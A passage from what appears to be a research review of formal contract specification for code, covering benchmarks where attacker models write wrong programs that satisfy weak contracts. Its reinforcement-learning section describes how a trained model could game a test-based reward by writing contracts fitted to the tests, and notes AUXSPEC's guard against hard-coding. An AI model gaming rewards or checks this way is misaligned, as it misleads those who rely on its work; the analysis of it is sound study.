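Claude Sonnet 5 then tried three times to implement each task under each version of the contract. The table shows how many of the 48 attempts met the intended contract.

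| Contract given to the implementer | Successful attempts (of 48) |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 14 (29.2%) |
| Repaired using candidates from the feedback loop | 30 (62.5%) |
| Repaired using witnesses from the first no-feedback set | 37 (77.1%) |
| Repaired using witnesses from the second no-feedback set | 39 (81.3%) |
| Original, complete contract | 44 (91.7%) |

The best repaired contracts thus led to 25 extra successes, compared with 30 for the complete contracts. The difference between 37 and 39 is too small to matter, especially as both sets of witnesses came from the same search prompt. The feedback loop's lower figure doesn't show that its witnesses were less useful, because for three tasks where the loop had found few witnesses, the repair used the best candidate available, which may not have been a witness.

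The low success rate under the weakened contracts is surprising because the implementer also had the English description and some of the test cases. The description of *Beautiful Year* plainly requires the earliest suitable year, yet only one of three attempts succeeded. Claude may have treated the contract as the real task and used the description only as background. Xie and colleagues also found that even correct contracts can mislead an implementer. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95.4% of their problems from the description alone, but for only 80.6% when it also had the contract.

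The experiment did not test repair without a witness. A model might have noticed what was missing just by comparing the weakened contract with the description, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the witness and how much from the chance to rewrite the contract.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, ran the comparison missing here, though on a different task. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and used a solver to check the answers against the machine's formal requirements. The model answered 55.4% correctly without feedback, 80.0% when it could revise its answers after seeing which requirements it had violated, and 98.5% when it also saw a concrete counterexample. The counterexamples clearly helped, but the model was correcting answers rather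 than specifications.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Spec-Harness*. They had three coding agents write contracts for Java programs, with or without a tool that scores how well a contract accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. The tool increased the share of tasks with an adequate contract by 3 to 16 percentage points, measured on test cases the agents had not seen. The increase was statistically significant in three of the six comparisons. Stronger contracts were harder to verify. On one set of tasks, the share of Claude Code's contracts that verified fell from 68% to 45%. The agents received only scores, so this study does not show what a concrete wrong program would add. Repair guided by such programs is a recent idea, and *VeriScale* (2026), which uses adversarial tests to evaluate specifications, still listed it as future work in May.

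Counting successful implementations is also an indirect way to judge a repaired contract, because Claude may write the right program even if the contract still accepts wrong ones. Attacking the repaired contracts again would test this directly.

### Planted gaps and other languages

Agrawal's attackers were told that every contract had a gap and were given eight examples of wrong behaviour. Someone attacking an ordinary contract has neither advantage, so the 59.0% success rate does not estimate how often a model would find a weakness that a specification author had overlooked. The experiment also could not measure how much effort attackers waste on contracts without gaps.

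Accidental gaps may also be smaller than planted ones. One of the 60 incomplete postconditions that Xie and colleagues found was for a program that returns the first and last positions of a value in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the value is absent. The contract had several clauses about the result but did not exclude other negative positions, so it accepted outputs such as [−9, −8]. An attacker would find it harder to notice one missing condition among many than to notice that a contract does not constrain the answer at all.

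The number of tasks is also small. Each method's 144 runs cover only 12 tasks, with 12 runs per task, so the runs are not all independent. Eight further tasks gave a similar result, with 49 successes in 96 runs for independent attempts and 21 in 96 for real feedback. Across all 20 tasks the difference was 30.8 percentage points, and an analysis that allowed for variation between tasks gave p = 0.0018. A few unusual tasks are therefore unlikely to explain the effect. But the main tasks are all short functions that a single expression can solve, and the experiment did not include programs with changing state or several modules. The IronFleet patch would not have fitted the required format.

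Agrawal is the study's only author, and the study would be hard to repeat exactly because the models ran with their providers' default settings, which can change. A replication by another group would add much more than further runs of the same design if it used contracts with accidental gaps and did not tell the attacking models whether a gap existed.

The effect did not appear when Agrawal tried other languages. In Dafny, the strongest models succeeded almost every time, which left little room for a difference between methods. Qwen succeeded in 23 of 24 runs with feedback and 21 of 24 without it. In Lean, the feedback loop succeeded in 14 of 48 runs and independent attempts in 12. The second no-feedback method, which had matched independent attempts exactly in Verus, succeeded in only 8. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but none suggests that feedback does harm.

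Agrawal suggests that feedback has more opportunity to steer a model towards the intended behaviour in Verus, because Rust's strict rules on types, memory and arithmetic produce more errors to correct. Nobody has tested this. In a related result, *AlgoVeri* found that Gemini 3 Flash eliminated most of its syntax and type errors in Dafny within a few rounds but kept making them in Verus for all 15. An attacker in Verus may also spend its later calls trying to fix compiler errors. There is so far no evidence that withholding feedback makes an attacker more successful in Dafny or Lean.

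## VeriScale and Verus-SpecGym: wrong programs turned into tests

Agrawal used each witness to repair one contract, but a witness can also help test new contracts for the same task. When the wrong program gives a wrong output for a valid input, every good contract for the task must reject that input-output pair, so the pair can serve as a negative test. An invalid input can also be a negative test, because the precondition should reject it. Positive tests are pairs of valid inputs and correct outputs, which a contract should accept.

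For sorting, a program that always returns an empty list gives a negative test with input [3,1,2] and output []. A contract that requires only a sorted result accepts this pair, so it fails the test. A contract that also requires the output to be as long as the input passes, but it is still too weak and fails a second test with input [3,1,2] and output [1,1,1].

If a contract accepts even one wrong output for a valid input, some wrong program satisfies it. We can build one by taking a correct program that meets the contract and changing its answer for that input alone. A failed test of this kind is therefore nearly as informative as a witness, but a passed test shows only that the contract rejects one output for one input. An attacker who reads the new contract and writes a program for it can find a gap that no earlier wrong output revealed.

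### From 13 wrong outputs per task to 1,114

*Verina* (2025) is a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with an English description, a contract, a reference implementation and tests. People inspected and revised every task, and the tests run every line of the reference implementation. Running every line does not show how well the tests distinguish correct contracts from wrong ones, since a few valid inputs may be enough to do it. The average task had about 6 correct input-output pairs, 13 wrong outputs and fewer than one invalid input.

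*VeriScale* describes a way to enlarge such a collection using programs that exploit weak contracts:

1. GPT-5.3-Codex proposes 40 inputs for each task. A mutation tool makes up to 15 variants of each, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.
2. Lean checks each input against the task's true precondition. For a function that converts binary digits to a number, [1,2,1] is invalid because 2 is not a binary digit. The reference implementation computes the correct output for each valid input.
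3. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, write contracts for the task.
4. GPT-5.3-Codex, acting as the attacker, reads each contract and writes five programs that should satisfy it while giving wrong answers.
5. VeriScale runs these programs on the valid inputs. It keeps an output only if it differs from the reference output and the model-written contract accepts it.

The attacker's prompt suggests returning a constant, returning the input unchanged or inventing data of the right shape. It forbids `sorry`, Lean's command for skipping a proof, and tricks that change the meaning of the contract. For instance, a Lean program could redefine "less than or equal to" so that it holds for any two numbers, and every list would then count as sorted.

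When the attacker finds no way to exploit the model-written contracts, VeriScale removes requirements from the true specification and has the attacker exploit the weakened version, much as Agrawal planted gaps in complete contracts. This fallback provides negative tests even for tasks where the models wrote good contracts, but those tests may represent mistakes that no model would make.

Unlike Agrawal, VeriScale does not require a proof that the attacking program satisfies the contract on every input. A program that violates the contract on half the inputs can still supply wrong outputs that the contract accepts on the other half. Skipping the proof makes tests easier to produce, but the programs that supply the outputs are not necessarily witnesses. VeriScale also compares each output with a single reference output, so it may record a second correct answer as wrong. A good contract would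 then fail the test for accepting that answer.

The whole expansion cost $58.89 in model calls, or about 31 cents per task. The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from 12.69 to 1,114.

### What the larger suite caught

For the Verina task advanced_3, a model-written postcondition rejected the wrong outputs in the original suite but accepted wrong outputs that VeriScale added. Wrong outputs invented without looking at a contract are often so implausible that even a poor contract rejects them.

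A sorting task from the same benchmark shows why the attackers' outputs are harder to reject. *VeriScale* lists seven wrong sorting programs and runs them on [0,−1,−2,−3,−4], for which the right answer is [−4,−3,−2,−1,0]. One program reverses the list and happens to be right. The other six produce five different wrong outputs, which expose different omissions:

| What the program does | Output | "Sorted" | "Sorted, equal length" | "Same elements" |
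|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the first element, or returns all zeros | [0,0,0,0,0] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| counts up from 0 | [0,1,2,3,4] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| returns an empty list | [] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| keeps only the first element | [0] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| returns the input unchanged | [0,−1,−2,−3,−4] | rejects | rejects | accepts |

GPT-5.5 wrote contracts that passed every test for 130 tasks (68.78%) on the original suite and 84 (44.44%) on the enlarged one. The other seven models also scored lower on the enlarged suite. GPT-5.5 had not written any of the contracts that the attacker exploited, so different models' contracts seem to have similar gaps.

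Weak postconditions may not account for all 46 lost tasks. The enlarged suite also has about 63 times as many correct pairs, which can expose over-restrictive contracts, and 183 times as many invalid inputs, which can expose loose preconditions. GPT-5.5's score for writing programs, which is tested only with correct pairs, also fell, from 96.83% to 86.24%.

The larger suite also left fewer contracts undecided. Lean sometimes cannot determine whether a contract accepts a particular pair, which can leave the contract undecided. Depending on how these contracts are counted, Claude Opus 4.7's score was between 64.55% and 77.78% on the original tests, and between 45.50% and 50.26% on the larger suite. The range narrowed because one definite failure is enough to reject a contract, and more tests give more chances to find one.

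### Choosing a smaller suite

A large suite takes longer to run, so VeriScale also selects a smaller one. For each correct input-output pair t, let K(t) be the set of attacking programs that give a different output on that input. VeriScale aims to choose a small group of pairs whose sets K(t) together contain every attacking program that the full suite can expose. This is a set-cover problem.

Finding the smallest group can take an impractical amount of computing, so VeriScale uses a greedy method. It first chooses the pair that exposes the most programs, then repeatedly adds the pair that exposes the most of those remaining. Once the chosen pairs expose every program, it adds further pairs that expose many programs, up to about 50 per task. It keeps the wrong outputs that belong to the chosen inputs and discards the other wrong outputs.

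In the sorting example, [0,−1,−2,−3,−4] exposes all seven programs except the one that reverses the list. The input [3,1,2] exposes all seven, because its reverse, [2,1,3], is not sorted. The greedy method would choose [3,1,2] first and could then stop if it had no places left to fill.

The smaller suite keeps about 202 wrong outputs per task, 18% of the number in the full suite. All eight models scored close to their full-suite results on it. Evaluating a model's contracts took an average of 24 minutes with the smaller suite, 31 with the full suite and 17 with the original.

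This method guarantees that the smaller suite still exposes the same wrong *programs*, but not that it exposes the same weak *contracts*. For example, the earlier sorting contract that compares sets of elements instead of multisets passes every negative test based on [3,1,2], although it wrongly accepts [1,1,3] as the output for [3,3,1].

Running the seven programs on more inputs would not expose the gap in the set-based contract, because each program gives the right answer whenever the contract accepts its output. Repeating the first element, for example, satisfies the contract only when all the elements are equal, and then the output is correct. An attacker who read the contract could expose the gap immediately by dropping the duplicates and padding the sorted list, as in the earlier example.

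### Adding tests while writing the contract

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds tests while a model is still writing the contract. The system splits the English description into separate requirements and links each test to the requirements it checks. When a contract passes all the tests, a model reads it and tries to write one that it fails. If the model finds such a test, the system adds it to the suite, and the model repairs the part of the contract that caused the failure.

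One of their tasks is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for breaking ties. In [1,2], each number appears once, so the tie-breaking rule decides the answer. The first contract accepted 2, which is wrong. The system had linked this test to the tie-breaking requirement, so the model could correct the tie-breaking clause without rewriting the others.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% for writing contracts on Verina, measured with Verina's original tests. The score would probably be lower on VeriScale's larger suite. The system attacks contracts with individual input-output pairs, so it does not prove that any one wrong program satisfies the contract on every input.

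### Tests from programming contests

VeriScale needs a reference implementation and a language model that can generate plausible mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* instead takes its negative tests mainly from mistakes people made in Codeforces programming contests. After a participant's program passes the official tests, another participant may propose an input designed to break it, which Codeforces calls a hack.

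If Codeforces finds that the proposed input is invalid, the input becomes a negative test for preconditions. If it is valid, the program under attack runs on it, and the site's checker checks whether the output is correct. A wrong output becomes a negative test, and a correct one becomes a positive test. The checker can accept several correct answers to the same problem, which VeriScale cannot do because it compares outputs with a single reference output.

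The resulting benchmark has 581 problems, with an average of 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong outputs each. Models read a problem and write its contract, a precondition and a postcondition, in Verus. To test a contract on a pair, the evaluator first tries to prove in Verus that the contract accepts the pair or that it rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator compiles the contract into ordinary Rust and runs it.

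The table shows how many of the 581 problems each model solved, first with positive tests alone and then with the negative tests added.

| Model | Positive tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

About 109 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 445 apparently successful contracts accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. Difficulty with the programming problem itself often did not explain the model's faulty contracts. Among the problems where its contract was faulty, there were 187 that had only one right answer for each input and that the model had also tried to solve in Python. It solved 153 of them.

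Unlike VeriScale's wrong outputs, those from hacks come from programs that people wrote to solve the problem and that had already passed the official tests, so they are likely to represent subtle mistakes. In one problem, the task is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex's contract checked that the sticks formed a rectangle but left out the requirement to minimise the ratio, so it accepted suboptimal answers.

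### Patching a contract to pass the tests

A small number of tests can miss a lot, as the contract that accepted (3,6) shows. The task is to divide all the integers in a range into pairs with no common factor above 1, but the contract, written by GPT-5.3-Codex, checked only that the two numbers in a pair were not both even. Two hacks exposed the error, both using the range from 3 to 6 and the pairs (3,6) and (4,5).

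A program that pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on produces this wrong answer. The problem guarantees that each range starts and ends on numbers of different parity, so every pair contains one even and one odd number. The program therefore satisfies the faulty contract on every valid range.

Suppose the model repairs the contract by adding that the two numbers must not both be multiples of 3. The repaired contract now passes both tests and still accepts every correct answer, but it also accepts (5,10). A new attacker could correctly pair neighbouring numbers on every range except 5 to 10, where it returns (5,10), (6,7) and (8,9). This program satisfies the repaired contract on every range but is wrong on that one.

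More tests reduce this risk, but only for the kinds of mistake they represent. *Verus-SpecGym* estimates how many failures a smaller suite would have found. If a contract passes P of T tests, the chance that a random selection of k tests includes at least one it fails is

1 − C(P,k) / C(T,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a contract accepts 2 of a problem's 55 wrong outputs. A random selection of 10 would expose it one time in three, and a selection of 25 about 71% of the time.

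For most kinds of test, the first few dozen found nearly all the failures that the full suite found, which suggests that adding more tests from the same source would help little. The result does not show how many faulty contracts remain, because the calculation counts only failures that the full suite can detect. The curve would flatten even if no participant had ever submitted a program that paired 5 with 10.

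### What a model judge missed

A language model can judge a contract without tests by reading it alongside the problem description. *Verus-SpecGym* compared this method with testing on 527 contracts written by GPT-5.3-Codex, using the same model as the judge. The judge also saw a few of the official examples.

| Judge's verdict | Contract passed all tests | Contract failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 310 | 49 |
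| Incorrect | 26 | 142 |

The judge approved 49 of the 191 contracts that failed a test, or 25.7%. Each of these contracts is wrong on a specific input or output. Some reject correct answers, so not all of them are weak.

The judge's rejections of 26 contracts that passed every test are harder to interpret. Some may be false alarms, but others may point to gaps that the tests missed. The comparison used only one judge, which may have repeated the same misreadings of the problems. A different model might have caught more of the 49.

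### Rewarding contracts that reject wrong outputs

Negative tests can also provide a training signal, as in SpecRL, where Huang and colleagues train a model to write contracts for existing Dafny programs. To make the tests, a language model proposes inputs and the existing program computes the correct outputs. The language model then replaces each correct output with several wrong ones, without writing an attacking program. The team spent about $250, or 5 cents per program, to make 58,256 negative tests for 5,002 programs.

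Each attempt at a contract can earn a reward of up to 1:

reward = 0.05 (readable code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

An attempt must pass each stage before it can score on the next. One program in the study, `findItem`, reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference contract requires a matching item to exist whenever the program answers "true", but puts no condition on the answer "false", so a program that always answers "false" satisfies it. The contract rejects 2 of the 8 wrong outputs and would score 0.625.

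A better contract adds that the answer must be "true" if the first item matches. It rejects 5 of the 8 and earns a reward of about 0.81, though a program that checks only the first item still satisfies it. The contract SpecRL's model eventually wrote requires "true" exactly when at least one item matches, and earns the full reward.

The *Re:Form* study described earlier rewarded a contract if it was at least as strong as a reference contract. On `findItem`, the second contract already meets that standard, so this reward would not train the model to improve it. Huang and colleagues compared a reward of this kind with their own on 232 longer programs not used in training. The results below are averages over single attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model.

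| Training | Contract verifies | Wrong outputs rejected | Provably at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Reward for matching the reference | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| Reward for rejecting wrong outputs | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

SpecRL did best on all three measures, although nearly 90% of its attempts still failed to verify. Because Dafny checks a call against the called method's contract, a stronger contract for one method can make another easier to prove. This may explain why the new reward also increased the share of attempts that verified.

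Negative tests alone would be a poor reward, because the postcondition `ensures false` rejects every output, correct or wrong. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage for a smaller model, the share of wrong outputs that its contracts rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but the share of contracts that verified fell below its level before reinforcement learning.

Requiring verification prevents that problem but leaves a subtler one. For `Max`, which returns the largest element of an array or −1 if the array is empty, Huang and colleagues give four negative tests. Three use the array [3,1,4,1,5] and one uses the empty array. The following contract is true of the program and rejects all four wrong outputs:

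```
ensures a[..] == [3,1,4,1,5] ==> m == 5
ensures a[..] == [] ==> m == -1
```

This contract would earn a reward of 1 if Dafny could prove it, but it would also accept a program that returns −1 for an empty array and 5 for everything else, including [7]. The model doesn't see the tests, so it is unlikely to write a contract so blatantly fitted to them. But it trains on the same programs and tests 20 times, and could learn to favour clauses that happen to reject those tests' outputs.

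The results on new programs are some evidence against this, but the same process generated the tests for those programs, so a model that had learned to reject only the usual kinds of wrong output would still score well. The comparison with reference contracts, where the share roughly doubled, is more reassuring because it does not depend on sampled outputs.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, guarded more directly against this kind of fitting when they trained models to write Lean contracts from English descriptions. Their reward combines positive and negative tests with the verdicts of language-model judges. It falls to zero if a model hard-codes the answers to the tests, and a test counts only if it uses something the model wrote. On Verina, the larger of their two models raised its single-attempt score from 7.2% to 84.5%. Experts reviewed 100 contracts that had passed the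 team's own tests and judges, and found ten wrong.

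## SWE-Proof: attacks on specifications for real software fixes

Fixes to real software are harder to specify than programming-contest problems, which usually have precise descriptions and need only one short function. The request for a fix is often an informal bug report, and the changed code depends on many functions that stay the same. In September 2026, Ma, Mikek and colleagues published *SWE-Proof*, which provides formal specifications for 500 such fixes. Language-model agents wrote the specifications, and before release other agents attacked them by searching for wrong programs that satisfied them.

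The fixes come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half concern Django, a framework for building websites. Each issue comes with the correct patch, the code change made by the project's developers, and hidden tests for checking other patches. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, software engineers selected the 500 issues from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each candidate. The median correct patch adds four lines and removes two.

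For each issue, the agents wrote separate specifications for three verifiers: Nagini, which checks Python programs annotated with contracts; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean; and Lean itself. They wrote a fourth version in structured English, which no tool can verify. Ma and colleagues call one issue in one of these four forms a bundle. They also applied the process to 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with much larger patches. Most of their totals combine the two collections.

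A specification models only the functions that matter to the fix. If one of them calls a function that the patch does not change, the specification can describe that function with an axiom, a statement that the proof assumes to be true. The agents tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs.

Each formal specification also comes with a reference implementation, which mirrors the correct patch and must pass verification, and a version containing the original bug, which must fail it. The second requirement excludes contracts such as `ensures true`, but a contract can reject the original bug and still accept many other wrong programs.

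### Who sees the correct patch

The agent that writes a specification receives the issue, the project's code, the correct patch and the tests. It decides which functions to model and how to represent their data. For Lean, another agent then completes the proof.

Four attackers then run separately, and none receives the correct patch. The strength attacker looks for weak contracts. The others check whether the specification matches the issue, whether the verified program matches the real patch, and whether the specification reveals the patch.

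Ma and colleagues withhold the patch because an agent that already knows the fix cannot judge whether the specification reveals it, and because an agent that wrote a specification has already settled on one reading of the issue. This resembles the separation of builder and checker that Sion and April recommend, except that here the checker also has less information than the builder.

The strength attacker must write an implementation that a reader of the issue would call wrong but that still verifies. It can use the specification, the project's code and the verifier. A claim that a contract looks weak does not count as evidence, because only running the verifier can show that the contract accepts a wrong program.

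A candidate that verifies may still be correct, so SWE-Proof turns it into a real patch and runs the hidden tests. It treats the candidate as a legitimate alternative if the patch passes, and the specification as weak if the patch fails.

The hidden tests can miss errors, as another experiment in *SWE-Proof* shows. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues, but only 58.2% also survived a search for inputs on which the patch behaved differently from the correct one. A wrong program could therefore pass both verification and the hidden tests and be counted as a legitimate alternative.

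The tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 issues, chosen because its model o3 did not solve them consistently, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. On such an issue, a correct program that verifies against a good specification could fail the tests and be counted as evidence against the specification.

### An attack on a one-line fix

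One of the Django issues shows how an attack works. A Django program can hold an object in memory that represents a database row, and the object's primary key identifies that row. When the program deletes the row, Django normally sets the key to `None` to record that the row no longer exists. For the simplest deletions, however, Django took a shortcut that left the old key in place. The correct patch adds one line to clear it.

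The shortcut must also use exactly one database query, which one of the hidden tests checks. The Nagini specification therefore models the database as well as the object. An early version let a program read the database's records of past deletions without counting it as a query, and the attackers found two wrong programs that exploited this.

One of them deleted the row, ignored the count the deletion returned, and instead read the count from the database's record of the last deletion. Suppose the object's key is 7. The program deletes row 7, reads from the record that one row was removed, sets the key to `None` and returns 1. These values are all correct, so the program satisfied the contract. In real Django, though, reading the record takes a second query.

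The other program read the database's count of past deletions before deleting the row, which also takes an extra query. Ma and colleagues later turned a closely related program into a real patch and ran the hidden tests on it three times. Each time, the patch failed the test that allows only one query.

### Rewriting the specification instead of patching it

The agents rewrote the specification so that a program has no permission to read any of the database's records. The quickest repair would have been to add clauses that forbid these two ways of reading the database, but the next attacker could have read some other record.

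The new version gives the program permission to delete once. The deletion produces a receipt showing which row it removed and how many rows were affected, and the contract requires the returned count to match the receipt. Both earlier attacks now fail when they try to read the records, because Nagini checks that a program has permission for every value it reads.

This follows a general rule in *SWE-Proof*. If a wrong program passes verification, the specification goes back to the modelling stage, where an agent reconsiders what it should describe. The agent doesn't just add conditions until that program fails, because a specification patched this way gradually becomes a list of past attacks instead of a description of the task. The clause about multiples of 3 in the earlier number-pairing example had the same weakness.

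Agrawal's witness-guided repairs, by contrast, were small additions to the contract. The Django case is a good argument for rewriting, but Ma and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of repair experimentally. Rewriting also takes more work, since the reference implementation has to pass verification again and every earlier attack has to fail again.

The rewritten specification then faced 20 candidates, some of which repeated the earlier attacks. Nagini rejected 18 of them, including these:

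- One cleared the key only if it was not zero.
- One tried to delete the row again after the database had refused.
- One reported a refusal without asking the database.
- One did the job correctly and then entered an endless loop.

Another candidate tried to forge the permission to delete, but Nagini could not translate it, so it counted neither for nor against the specification. The last candidate verified. It cleared the key before the deletion and restored it if the database rejected the deletion, which has the same effect as the correct patch. It passed all 41 hidden tests, so it was the legitimate alternative mentioned earlier.

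The number of failed attacks tells us little about a specification unless we know what the specification models. The Velvet version of the same specification requires only that the key be cleared and that the returned count equal a count supplied as an input. It does not model a database, so no candidate program can make an extra query. All nine of an attacker's candidates failed against it, even though it omits the requirement that two of the earlier attacks had exploited.

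### Reading the audit table

*SWE-Proof* reports the following results from the four attackers on 3,002 bundles:

| Attacker | What it tries to produce | Clear | Finding | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | a wrong implementation that verifies | 2,997 | 2 | 2 |
| Faithfulness | a case where the specification and the issue disagree | 3,002 | 0 | 0 |
| Fidelity | an unjustified step between the verified program and the real patch | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
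| Disclosure | the correct patch, worked out from the specification | 2,984 | 18 | 0 |

Each attacker filed one report per bundle, and a report could cover many candidates. "Clear" means the attacker found no successful attack, and "finding" means it found one. "Inconclusive" means the attacker could neither build an attack nor approve the bundle within its budget, and this result counts against the bundle. The release excludes the four bundles that the strength attacker did not clear. The strength row adds up to 3,001, and the paper does not account for the missing report.

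About a quarter of the bundles are the structured-English versions. No verifier can run on them, so the rule that execution decides applies only to the rest.

The clean record for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with one of the paper's examples, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue is that a function returns a threshold above 1 when every score is a probability, and the suggested fix is to cap the thresholds at 1. The developers instead changed the first threshold to infinity. Both the hidden tests and the specification require that value, so a program that follows the issue's suggestion fails verification.

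Ma and colleagues discuss this case and mark it as an exception because the specification has to reveal part of the patch. But the faithfulness attacker was supposed to look for this kind of disagreement, and it cleared every bundle. It either missed the disagreement or did not count it, so its clearing a bundle is weak evidence that the specification matches the issue.

### The wrong programs that became tests

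When an attack succeeds, the wrong program joins the specification's test suite, where each program is labelled with the result the verifier should give. The suites contain 15,628 wrong implementations, and the verifiers reject all of them. Of these, 11,063 are for the 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 4,565 are for the tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

The 15,628 wrong programs include the original bugs and programs that agents deliberately made almost correct, so not all of them are successful attacks. Ma and colleagues say that most of the wrong programs come from attacks that once worked, but they give no count.

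The suites also contain 7,854 correct implementations, and the verifiers accept all of them. Without these implementations, a contract that rejected every program would pass. Some of them reorder the statements of the reference implementation or use a different algorithm, which helps expose over-restrictive contracts.

A proof can fail even when the program is correct, so a rejection counts in the suites only if the verifier's error concerns the intended property. In Velvet and Lean, each wrong program also needs a specific input on which it violates the contract and the reference implementation does not.

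Running all 23,482 tests took 87 hours of computing, about ten times as long as verifying the released specifications. Nagini took 46 minutes to reject one of the wrong programs.

The mutation check made small automatic changes to the reference implementations. The verifiers rejected 25,163 of the 25,457 mutants, or 99.2%. Another 211 verified, 177 of them in Nagini. The remaining 83, all in Nagini, neither verified nor counted as rejected. Nagini's contracts describe data that programs can modify, and they often leave more of a program's behaviour unconstrained than the Lean-based ones do.

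A specification passed this check if it rejected at least 80% of its mutants. Ma and colleagues did not require 100%, because some mutants are equivalent to the original program and others change only values that the specification is meant to leave unconstrained. The check could not run on 116 formal bundles because their programs contained nothing to mutate. One of these was the Nagini version of the Django fix, so its specification was tested only against the attacks and the original bug.

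### Why these are not detection rates

The figures above cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, the share of weak specifications that an attacker exposes, because agents revised the specifications until the attacks failed.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 draft specifications are weak. An attacker that exposes 90% of weak specifications finds 270, leaving 30 weak ones after repairs. An attacker that exposes 10% finds 30 and leaves 270. In both cases, the final record lists 1,000 specifications that survived every attack the attacker could devise.

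The same applies to the wrong programs in the test suites. A specification had to reject all of them to be released, so every released specification scores 100%. The mutation score is slightly more informative because the requirement was only 80%, but it measures how well the contracts reject small random changes, and most of the successful attacks were probably more complex than that.

Estimating a detection rate requires knowing how many weak drafts the attackers broke and how many they missed. *SWE-Proof* provides neither number, and acknowledges that its process makes the rate of findings close to zero. The test suites are still useful, because anyone who changes a specification can easily rerun the old attacks, and anyone who thinks of a new attack can add it.

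### Specifications written without the patch

Ma and colleagues also audited specifications that had not gone through this process. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the issue and the project's code, and asked for a specification and a program that satisfied it. The program verified almost every time, so the model had little difficulty producing proofs.

Three language-model auditors then judged each specification on five questions. To pass, a specification needed a majority of their votes on every question. Unlike the earlier attackers, the auditors saw the correct patch. They could also run programs through the verifier and test axioms against the real functions. The table shows the results as percentages of the 500 issues.

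| Result | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all five questions | 46.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Failed: omits part of the required behaviour | 52.2 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| Failed: rejects the intended behaviour | 11.2 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Failed: a wrong implementation could verify | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Failed: excludes a legitimate input | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Failed: relies on a false or improper axiom | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

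A specification can fail on several questions, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100. On average, 56% passed.

In four runs of the Nagini experiment, between 48.0% and 50.8% of specifications passed, slightly more than the table shows. But the model passed all four times on only 118 of the 500 issues, failed all four times on 139, and had mixed results on the other 243.

Across these four runs, the auditors rejected 1,002 of 1,997 specifications. They found that 126 of those rejected, about one in eight, would let a wrong implementation pass verification, and all 126 also omitted required behaviour. In another 559, omitted behaviour was the only fault. If the auditors had checked only whether a wrong implementation could pass verification, they would have missed most of the defective specifications.

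### A weak contract and a missing contract

The attacker works on one modelled function at a time, which explains why it can fail to break a specification that omits required behaviour. Without that limit, it should be able to break the specification, because a program can get the omitted behaviour wrong and still verify.

Suppose an issue asks an online shop to apply a 20% discount to both the price on the screen and the price on the receipt. The function `show_price` produces the screen price, and `make_receipt` produces the receipt price. The specification models only `show_price`, and for an item that costs 100 it allows only 80. The verifier will reject every wrong version of `show_price` that an attacker tries, but `make_receipt` can still put 100 on the receipt.

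The set of admitted outputs for `show_price` contains only the right answer, but `make_receipt` has no contract, so nothing restricts its output. A weak function contract accepts a wrong version of a function that the specification models. Missing coverage means that the specification leaves out some behaviour the task requires. Either fault makes the whole specification weak, because it accepts a program that the task rules out. Attacking each modelled function can find weak contracts but not missing coverage.

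Letting the attacker change any function in the project would not solve the problem. No specification in this benchmark describes a whole project, so an attacker could defeat every one of them by damaging an unrelated function. Someone would need a list of what the issue requires to decide which changes count, and an incomplete list caused the original fault.

Missing coverage should be more common when a fix involves several parts of a program, and the results fit this. In the four Nagini runs, specifications passed the audit for 52.5% of fixes confined to one file but only 32.0% of fixes that changed several files.

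Omissions within a single function are easier to attack. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) includes a Python function whose contract covered only the case where a condition is true. An attacker could write a program that handles that case correctly but returns a wrong answer when the condition is false. In this example, making the task's constraints explicit led the model to add the missing case.

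### The date that became a status code

A specification can also omit behaviour inside a function it models if it simplifies the function's output too much. Another Django issue concerns a form in which users choose a date. The form's code already handles an impossible date, such as 31 February 2021, by returning the text "2021-2-31". But the year 1234567821345678 is too large for Python's date function, so the program crashes if a user submits it. The correct patch returns "0-0-0" in that case, which the form then rejects as invalid.

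Claude's specification represented the result as a code, 0 for a valid date and 1 for anything else, instead of modeling the text. Both kinds of bad date therefore produced a 1, and the contract could not distinguish "0-0-0" from any other text.

All three auditors rejected the specification because it omitted the text. They still agreed that it passed the question about wrong implementations, after confirming that the original buggy program failed to verify. Under the specification's simplified version of the task, a program only had to return the right code.

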